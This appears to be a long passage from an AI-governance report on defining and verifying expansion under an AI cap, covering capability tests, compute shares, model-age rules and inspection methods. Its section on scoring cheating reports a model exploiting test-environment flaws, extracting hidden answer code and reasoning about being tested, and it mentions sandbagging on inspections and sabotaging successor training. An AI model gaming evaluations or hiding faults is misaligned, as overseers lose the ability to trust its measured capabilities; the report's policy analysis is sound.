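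ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Under a cap, a party would want its own models to score low, so it would argue for the simplest harness, the shortest reasoning time and the least helpful instructions. The rules would therefore have to use the highest score that competent testers can get. Even then, a party could object that testers had given a rival's model less help than they gave its own.

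Testers also have to decide how to score cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes put the horizon above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

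Neither way of scoring is clearly right for a cap. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but has shown some skill at breaking into software, which the cap may be meant to limit. METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment. A model that recognises a test could behave differently outside it, and a party could train a model to do badly whenever a task looked like an inspection. METR worried that future models with fewer visible faults may only have learned to hide them, and said outsiders could not rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

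### Better tools for an unchanged model

The frozen party's fifth change is to give its old model better tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large gain from this kind of change. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only a sixth as much text. The weights and the training compute stayed the same.

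Longer reasoning is another way to get more from the same weights. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning and put its time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks, and METR's longer horizons are not directly comparable because they come from different tasks. Still, much of what current models achieve evidently depends on the reasoning they do after training.

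Whether the party has expanded depends on what the cap covers. If it covers only the model's weights, the party has not expanded, because the weights are the same. If it covers the whole system, including tools and reasoning time, the party has expanded. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was similar to the first kind of cap. It would have treated a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model with other later changes as a "derivative" of the old one.

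The argument for a capability cap supports the second answer, because added capability is dangerous in the same way whether it comes from training or from software. But the whole system is hard to define. Customers connect models to software that the developer has never seen, and an improvement to someone else's search engine could put the party over the limit. Astra can also write its own tools. In one harness that let it run code, it wrote maze solvers and small software libraries for the games it was playing.

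A workable compromise would cap the model but test it with the best tools and the longest reasoning time that the parties can agree on. They would record each existing model's score under those conditions when they signed the agreement. If a party later developed better tools, testers would rerun its existing model with them and count any gain as expansion, unless the party withheld the tools from users. If the party trained a successor, testers would run both models with both sets of tools to see how much of the gain came from the new weights and how much from the new software. This rule would not work for a model whose weights the party had published, because a party can control tools and reasoning time only on its own computers.

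### A tolerance and what it lets through

As with missiles, the tolerance has to be wider than the measurement error. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has an interval of 5 to 40 hours, so an unlucky pair of measurements could make an unchanged model appear to have improved eightfold. To rule out false accusations of this kind, a cap would have to count a successor as expansion only if its measured horizon was more than eight times the old one.

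METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every four months. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so the rule would allow a year of progress at the frontier. A party whose model could handle 10-hour tasks could replace it with one that handled 80-hour tasks, or two working weeks. The parties could instead accept some risk of error. If the two measurements have independent errors of that size, a tolerance of about 4.3 times would produce a false accusation in roughly one case in forty and still allow more than eight months of progress. Giving both models the same tasks would cancel some of the error and allow a tighter rule. But the choice of how to score cheating changed the result by a factor of at least 24, which is more than any reasonable tolerance could cover.

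A tolerance on the ECI would have similar effects. Suppose the parties allow an increase of 5 points, a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On a test with the slope of ARC-AGI and a difficulty 20 points above the old model's capability, the expected score would rise from 1.5 to 4.1 percent. If the test consisted of attempts to break into well-defended computers, an attacker who could try many times would succeed nearly three times as often with the new model.

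### Tests as an alarm

Defenders of capability tests can reply that a test too imprecise to serve as the limit may still be good enough to show when another limit needs changing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses compute in a similar way, as a filter to select models for closer examination. The parties could instead limit compute and lower that limit when test results rise faster than they expected. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would use capability scores to adjust how companies divide their compute, and would keep some of the tests private so that companies could not train for them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research in advance. If a company passed one, governments would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work.

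An alarm can tolerate more error than a limit, because a false alarm leads to a review, whereas a mistaken measurement under a limit would outlaw a model that should be allowed. Reviewers can also weigh evidence that doesn't reduce to one number. METR had no reliable time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That judgment is useful, but it would be a weak basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

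The reply is convincing as long as the consequences of a high score remain open to discussion. If a high score automatically cut a party's compute, the party would have the same reasons to score low as under a capability cap. Outside testers could also lose their access, which currently depends on company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Investigating an alarm also takes time. METR's work at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, and a horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 55 percent in that time. The parties would therefore have to set the alarm well below the level they want to avoid, to allow for measurement error and growth during the investigation.

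## Growth in use and the share of compute spent on research

A model's score on a capability test does not depend on how many copies its owner runs, so the frozen party can run ten times as many copies of its old model and stay within a cap on capability. It also stays within a cap on training compute, because it trains nothing. A hardware cap limits the number of copies only loosely, since the party can move chips from training to inference or reduce the compute used for each answer.

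### One system and many copies

The total work a party can do with AI is the number of copies it runs multiplied by what each copy gets done. For some tasks, extra copies can't make up for a lack of ability. If a model has no chance of breaking into a well-defended computer, a thousand copies have no chance either. But if each attempt has a small chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

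1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, ten attempts give an 18 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 87 percent. An attacker running many copies of a model can therefore get results that would otherwise require a much better model, as long as failed attempts do little to set the attacker back.

Commercial users have little reason to regard running more copies of a model as expansion. A shop that uses a model to answer customers' questions gets the same answers as before, but waits less and perhaps pays less. Even the strict treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI applications while halting dangerous advances.

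Military planners in the United States and China, however, are likely to see a tenfold increase in the other country's AI copies as a very large expansion. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack argues that even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

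People who worry about automated AI research also have reason to count copies. Forethought, the research organisation that published Parrack's article, argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Research would speed up by a smaller factor than the number of researchers, because it can't be split perfectly into parallel tasks. Parrack suggests that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a rival might do research 1.9 times as fast. If the same relation held at larger scales, ten times the compute would make research a little over three times as fast.

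If the parties fear automated research most, they should define expansion by what the copies of a model are doing. The frozen party could then run ten times as many copies for its customers, but running ten times as many to design its next model would count as expansion. Such a rule has to distinguish research from customer use on chips that can do both.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

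In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, proposed such a rule for American companies. Each company would have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The government could raise the customer minimum to 100 percent to impose an immediate, temporary pause.

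Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of the projects in the 25 percent, with limited exceptions, and would not have to judge whether each project really concerned safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

A company that must publish everything may keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum once the arrangement produced safety progress without much capability progress.

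### Disclosing how compute is used

In November two members of the group published a proposal for a simpler cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would limit research that improves capabilities to about 15 percent of a company's compute. To support the cap, the company would first log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data. It would convert the hours used on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classify each job with the help of AI and human reviewers. It would then publish the totals, and an outside auditor would verify them.

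Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a disclosure every two weeks on the proposal's website. Each would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. The table shows their two example disclosures, in which the figures are illustrative.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
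| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the data later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second example is slightly looser than the 15 percent cap and lets the company serve about two and a half times as many customers with the same chips. If the frozen party started from the first example, it could not achieve its tenfold increase by shifting chips alone, because moving every chip to serving customers would increase service only about fivefold. It would also have to halve the compute used for each answer.

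Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving AI. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control from people, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more durable. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

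One of their doubts is about the accounts. Dean and Larsen argue that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent. The same error would more than double the 5 percent that the August plan leaves for capabilities.

Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips needs such accounts, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on compute that nobody monitors. Lifland also argues that a cap should cover research as well as large training runs, because if only the runs are delayed, researchers keep finding better methods and capability may jump when the next run begins. Anthropic's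 postponement of pretraining carries this risk, since the company continued its smaller-scale research.

No company is known to have adopted the system. The firms that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The reported commitments don't cover how the companies divide their compute.

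### A share is not a level

A company that holds research to 15 percent of its compute can still do more research every year if it keeps buying chips. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, spends 64 of them on capabilities research, and then accepts the cap. If the fleet grows by a factor of g each year, research regains its old level after

t = ln(64 / 15) / ln(g)

With growth of 2.5 times a year, t is about 1.6 years. The table follows the same company for three years.

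| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Research without a cap (64%) | 64 | 160 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Research under a 15% cap | 15 | 38 | 94 | 234 |
| Share that would keep research at 15 units | 15% | 6% | 2.4% | 1% |

The assumed growth rate is realistic for the industry as a whole. The 1.6 years would shrink to 1.5 at Epoch AI's growth rate for the peak speed of the world's AI chips, which is 2.6 times a year. Research that consists mainly of inference would return to its old level in about 11 months at Epoch AI's rate for inference capacity, which is 4.6 times a year. A single company may grow faster or slower. The cap might speed up its growth, because a company that serves more customers earns more money for chips.

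*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model of AI development in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon. A cap that limits research to a constant share of compute cuts research compute once, then lets it grow as fast as before. If the model also holds for research compute, such a cap delays progress once but does not slow it afterwards.

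Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that keeping research's share of compute constant gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. They would prefer to gain it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models could help with safety work.

If the parties want to limit the amount of compute used for research, they can lower the permitted share each year, as in the last row of the table, or state the limit in H100-equivalents. A separate cap on total hardware would also limit that amount. The frozen party could then use the equivalent of 15,000 H100s for research, and would need 2.7 years for another training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

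### A minimum age for research models

Another of the August proposals restricts which models a company may use to help with AI research, without limiting compute. The company could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. METR estimates that models' time horizons have doubled about every four months, so a nine-month-old model would handle tasks roughly a fifth as long as the newest one could.

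The rule mainly slows a feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. If a new generation takes a year and AI contributes little, researchers lose some help but can carry on. If AI could build its own successor in a month, a nine-month wait would make each round take ten months. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect the rule to have its largest effect when progress is fastest. They add that the public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, and that the rule would delay any opportunity for a new model to sabotage the training of its successor.

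Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants human researchers to have time to study the new model, and proposes a legal wait of about 60 to 90 days that a regulator could extend. At METR's rate of doubling, a model 14 days behind the frontier handles tasks about 92 percent as long as the newest model can. A model 60 days behind handles tasks about 71 percent as long, and a model 90 days behind about 60 percent.

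An age limit allows more capable models as the frontier advances, so it doesn't fix a level either. As an alternative that would, Lifland and colleagues mention prohibiting the use in AI research of any model above a constant capability score. They think one country could do this alone only if it set the score fairly high.

The parties would also have to decide what date to count a model's age from. If every round of post-training reset the age to zero, a company that fixed a security flaw could not use the model as a research assistant for the next nine months. If updates never reset it, the company could keep improving an old model and use each new version immediately.

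### Cases between research and use

A company cannot count all inference as use, because reinforcement learning relies on inference to train models. In the hypothetical successor project described earlier, producing attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. If only the adjustments counted as research, a company could use 15 percent of its fleet for them and another 60 percent for the attempts, without counting the latter. Dean and Larsen class the attempts as internal inference, but they count internal inference as capabilities work when its output is used for training.

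That test is harder to apply to customers' conversations, because a company may decide to train on them months later. Dean and Larsen would have the log record whether each job feeds into training. They count conversations that the company paraphrases before training, and their examples add the compute used for those conversations to the capabilities total. Suppose a company uses 15 percent of its compute for research and 50 percent for customers, and later trains on a fifth of the customer data. Its capabilities share for the earlier period rises to 25 percent. The rules would need to let auditors correct old disclosures, or require the company to choose in advance which conversations to train on.

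Customers can also do research for the company. Lifland warns that a company could have an outside firm use its newest model for AI research and then share the results, or could itself use a competitor's model for the research. Either would look like ordinary customer use in the accounts of the company running the model.

Safety research is the most disputed case, since work that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful. Lifland and colleagues account for this in their projections by treating the 25 percent spent on safety as equivalent to another 5 percent spent on capabilities, which raises the effective capabilities share from 5 to 10 percent. Dean and Larsen use a stricter definition, under which any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they can't define the boundary precisely, but argue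 that the exact definition matters little as long as no work outside it greatly improves capabilities.

The strict definition is safer for a cap, but it could discourage useful safety work by making it compete with commercial research for the same 15 percent. The publication rule avoids that problem but gives the results to rivals. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and techtrenches.dev objects that the company decides which research qualifies. A cap would at least need an outside auditor to make that decision.

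### Plan A

The AI Futures Project intended these domestic rules as a step towards the international agreement it had described in *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that it would spread development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one (Axios' *First look* (2026)). The limits in Plan A therefore control the pace of progress rather than cap it permanently.

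According to Lifland and colleagues, Plan A uses broadly the same methods as their domestic proposals, including assessments of the risk each developer creates. Under a risk limit, a developer may build a more capable model if it can make a strong case that doing so is safe. Plan A also calls for making all AI research public and converting existing chips so that they can run models but not train them. Lifland and colleagues expect an international agreement to gain years, possibly decades, while the United States acting alone could gain about one year before China caught up.

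If a long agreement collapses, chips that serve customers can return to research, a danger that a short agreement largely avoids. In the table above, a company that abandoned the cap after three years could raise its research compute from 234 units to 1,000 almost at once. Growth in use may therefore be harmless while the agreement lasts but still increase what a party could do by leaving it. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with such reserves of chips. Converting the chips would also help, provided the owner could not easily reverse the conversion.

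### Objections and alternatives

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would restrict research only if a company crossed a threshold for dangerous automated research. The institute would then encourage the company to move compute and staff to other work, such as inference and new applications, so wider use would be one of the policy's aims.

Fist and colleagues, who wrote the institute's recommendations, are not certain that the benefits of slowing research outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulate badly. They want any measure to do little harm if automated research turns out not to be dangerous, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. A 15 percent cap serves the second aim well because it frees compute for customers, but it would restrict research even if the danger never appeared. The model-age rule serves the first aim better because it has less effect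 if AI never greatly speeds up its own development.

Lifland and colleagues reply that waiting for a threshold is risky. Governments may change their minds, or may not agree that a company has crossed one threshold until it has crossed a more dangerous one. Starting with a mild version would also give auditors practice.

Critics also fear that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article adds that each step in capability requires multiplying compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests. On the capability scale used by Ho and colleagues,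 cutting training compute from 64 units to 15 lowers a model's score by about a quarter of a point, or roughly five months of recent progress. The full loss would be larger because this figure leaves out the effect of slower research.

Parrack thinks the United States could accept such a cap because its main advantage is compute, not a lead of a few months in research. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI. That gap gives China a reason to reject a cap that restricts research but not use, unless the agreement also limits total hardware.

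## Which definitions inspectors can check

If the United States and China cap their total hardware, each will want to count the other's chips. Inspectors could do this fairly easily at known sites, but some definitions of expansion that better fit the purpose of a cap are much harder to check.

### Four tests

A definition is easy to verify if it passes four tests:

1. The quantity leaves evidence. A chip is a physical object with a serial number and a sales record, while a completed FLOP leaves some heat and perhaps an entry in a log.
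2. Inspectors can measure it before the party passes the limit. Once a prohibited model exists, its owner can copy the weights and hide them.
3. Inspectors can check it without learning secrets, such as a company's training methods or a government's military plans.
4. The measurement error is smaller than the margin that matters.

The lower the limit, the smaller the error must be. The frozen party's 100,000 H100s provide 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 351 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 0.7 million. To show that it had not secretly done the larger run in a given year, the party would have to account for at least 60 percent of its chip-hours, compared with 99.92 percent for the smaller run.

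### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. For the computing that a party declares, inspectors check that it produced its models and outputs in the way it claims, and that the models, data and code comply with the rules. Inspectors also have to establish that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

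An inspector can check a declared run by comparing a specific claim with records, chips and a finished model, but showing that no undeclared run exists means ruling out every place where one could have happened. A party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker, so perfect records of declared runs are of little use if that party can train a model elsewhere undetected.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Checking smaller projects would mean intruding on many more computer owners, and small violations are hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

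### Chip registries and site inspection

To set up a registry, each party lists its sites and the serial numbers of its chips. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Factories then report each new chip, and owners report every sale, failure and replacement. If an H100 fails, an inspector can match it to its replacement, as the IAEA could with Iran's centrifuges. Inspectors can also use the list to calculate the site's total TPP.

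In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they granted access. They would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer can spread training over several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the necessary lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore follow new chips from production to installation.

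Existing chips are harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for, ten times as many as the frozen party owns.

A chip could also prove its location. Servers in known places would send it a message, and it would sign a reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond would show that the chip was at most 150 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart expect the method to require chips with better protection against tampering.

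### Satellites and power meters

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier for satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and none of the smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site can hold about 10,000 H100s and usually has distinctive cooling equipment. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

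Newer chips allow more computing below the satellite limit. At Nvidia's power rating for Rubin sites, 10 megawatts can run 4,000 Rubins, which have the same TPP as about 35,000 H100s.

Inspectors inside a known site could clamp a probe around a chip's power cable to measure the current, which rises and falls in different patterns during training and inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports a test using 930 five-second samples from one Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. The classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen.

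Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested each disguise against a classifier that had seen only the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the hardest one, which an additional rule raised to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Inspectors could instead record the supply current of a GPU doing only permitted work, and have a monitor raise an alarm when the current later looks different. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

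One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at the observed rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, inspectors could perhaps respond only when many chips triggered alarms together. Kimpson's test used a small model on a single chip, so nobody knows how well this would work.

The method also needs an initial recording of only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model during this recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Inspectors can test the monitor with known training, but this does not expose every kind of corruption.

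### How much computing a power meter can miss

A cap in FLOP requires inspectors to know how much computing took place as well as what kind. A site's energy use during a given period is

energy = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead

The meter shows only the total energy used. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Inspectors must therefore allow for a range of possible operation counts, and the operator can hide computation within that range.

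Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. They report the most hidden computing that a meter could fail to rule out, as a fraction of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, this upper bound was 1.16, which exceeds one because operations on less precise numbers run faster. They also constructed a schedule in which an operator could hide at least 0.41. The upper bound fell to 0.059 with the most restrictions on the operator and the most information for inspectors, including from re-running the declared work.

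If the same fractions held for the frozen party's H100s, the party could, in the worst case, complete a hidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 50 days. Under the tightest restrictions, that run would take at least 2.7 years, but a run of 10²⁴ operations would still take only two days. So a power meter could help enforce a high limit on training compute, but not the lowest one in the published proposals. Even these results assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

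### Limits on links between chips

During training, chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights, while a chip serving customers mostly sends out text. Inspectors could therefore leave fast links within small groups of chips and restrict the links between groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else.

A full set of updates for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights is 2 terabytes. Sending it takes about 11 minutes at 25 gigabits per second, the bandwidth in the cluster definition by Scher and colleagues. If training requires 100,000 such exchanges between groups, the transfers alone take two years. Developers can reduce the number or size of the exchanges, so a bandwidth limit that works today may need tightening.

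Scher and Thiergart think governments could introduce link limits with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that the limits may do less to slow reinforcement learning, which needs less communication. A device could also record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for one.

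### Workload logs and partial re-running

Inspectors can check how much computing a party did, and for what, in four steps:

1. The operator keeps a job log like the one Dean and Larsen propose, together with the code, and regularly saves copies of a model's weights during training. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so that later changes would show.
2. Inspectors choose some of the entries at random.
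3. A data centre that both sides trust repeats the chosen work, starting from one saved copy, and compares the result with the next.
4. Inspectors add up the confirmed chip-hours and compare the total with what the site's chips could have done.

Inspectors don't need to repeat everything. If a fraction f of equally large entries is false, and re-running always exposes a false one, the number of entries they must check for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is

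k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

Suppose the frozen party hides a training run behind false entries in its log for the year. If the run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 40 percent of the entries would be false, and inspectors would have to re-run only six entries to have a good chance of finding a false one. If it used 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.08 percent would be false, and they would have to re-run about 3,700.

Companies can start logging now, but the rest of the system is not ready. Scher and Thiergart call the requirement for a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

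### Hardware attestation

With attestation, the chip provides evidence of what it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. At start-up, the chip checks that its basic software is genuine, then uses the key to sign a report on the software it has loaded. An inspector verifies the signature. In principle, this lets the inspector check whether a job complies with the rules without seeing the model or data.

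Some chips already have parts of this system, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that it needs more research before governments can rely on it. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, and the paper reports, citing earlier work, that the protected mode on current AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. China would also have to trust that an American company had not built a backdoor into the chip.

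Scher and Thiergart think adding a separate secure processor to existing chips is more promising, and estimate that developers could design and test one version in under two years. If the frozen party instead had to buy new chips to get attestation, the cap would need a replacement rule requiring the new fleet to be no more powerful than the old one.

### Hidden and military sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals it. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need four years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but less than three days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, though only under demanding conditions. No single detection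 method would rule out such a site, so the paper recommends combining satellite images with supply-chain checks.

Secret military sites are harder to inspect because a government may have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out, such as protecting weapons or intelligence work. But if the agreement exempts these sites, a party can move prohibited training there. The parties could compromise by registering the chips that go to military sites without inspecting how the military uses them. They would then have to assume that all of these chips could be used for training, and set the number of exempt chips accordingly.

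People may report violations that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence the methods that states could use soonest, but the success of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher suggests financial rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American programme that has paid more than $2 billion for reports of financial crime since 2010. Another precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site, although no member has ever used it.

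### How the definitions compare

The table rates each definition on the four tests, assuming inspectors have access to declared sites. It does not cover hidden sites.

| Definition | Leaves evidence? | Measurable before the limit? | Protects secrets? | Error small enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | yes | yes | mostly | yes |
| TPP | yes | yes | mostly | yes, with agreed ratings |
| Electric power | yes | yes | mostly | yes for power, no for computing |
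| Networked cluster size | yes | yes | partly | yes within a site, less so between sites |
| FLOP per training run | partly | yes, during the run | partly | for high limits only |
| Share of compute by purpose | partly | only with frequent reports | partly | doubtful |
| Effective compute | no | no | no | no |
| Capability score | yes, if inspectors can test the model | no | partly | only for large gains |
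| Limits on research | little | partly | no | no |

Chip count and TPP work best because inspectors can count chips and look up their ratings. If a company designed a chip for its own use, inspectors might have to measure its speed themselves. Power is just as easy to measure, but it does not determine the amount of computing. To measure the size of a networked cluster, inspectors must also trace cables and measure links, which reveals more about how the site works.

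Inspectors need logs to check a limit on FLOP per run, and re-running the work may expose code and data. But they can compare the developer's plan with the chip-hours used so far and intervene before the run ends. To check a limit on the share of compute used for research, they must also judge the purpose of each job. Even the error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve is large compared with their cap, and labeling jobs by purpose could reveal a company's research priorities.

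Effective compute fails all four tests because inspectors would need to know both how many FLOP a party used and how efficient its secret methods are. A capability test can protect some secrets if it runs in a secure part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and they can test a model only after the party has at least partly trained it.

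No physical measurement shows what a military AI model will do, a difficulty that missile inspectors did not face. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which had identical first stages, though a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could look for other physical differences between the missiles.

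Scher lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including AI systems that screen a company's code and auditors who work there full time. American regulators have similarly stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. An auditor in an AI laboratory would see the laboratory's most valuable ideas and could still miss a small experiment elsewhere.

### More assurance exposes more secrets

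In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. The two sides could not agree, so the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Daley uses the episode to argue that governments decide for political reasons how much uncertainty to accept.

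Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. To check a run, inspectors might ask about chip stocks, network links and workloads. They could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Information that reassures a rival can also help it in a war, a general problem that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in earlier arms control and that Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite.

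AI could make the problem worse, because better analysis extracts more information from the same data. A series of harmless-looking totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the figures until it had better tools. Daley expects a feedback loop in which a country that fears spying releases less data, leaving its rival less certain that the country is complying. Opponents of the agreement then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying, so a better monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach.

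To slow this loop, Daley proposes "filterability", in which inspectors would receive the answer to a compliance question separately from other information, and the inspected party could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. New START similarly let the host cover re-entry vehicles while inspectors counted them. Daley acknowledges that it is uncertain whether this can work for AI. The problem is also smaller for definitions that rely on chip counts, which reveal the size of a site, than for those that require auditing research, which reveals what a laboratory knows.

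### RAND's model of restraint

Even accurate inspections restrain a party only if it would lose more by getting caught than it would gain by cheating. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Sytsma and Moon model two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it decides whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

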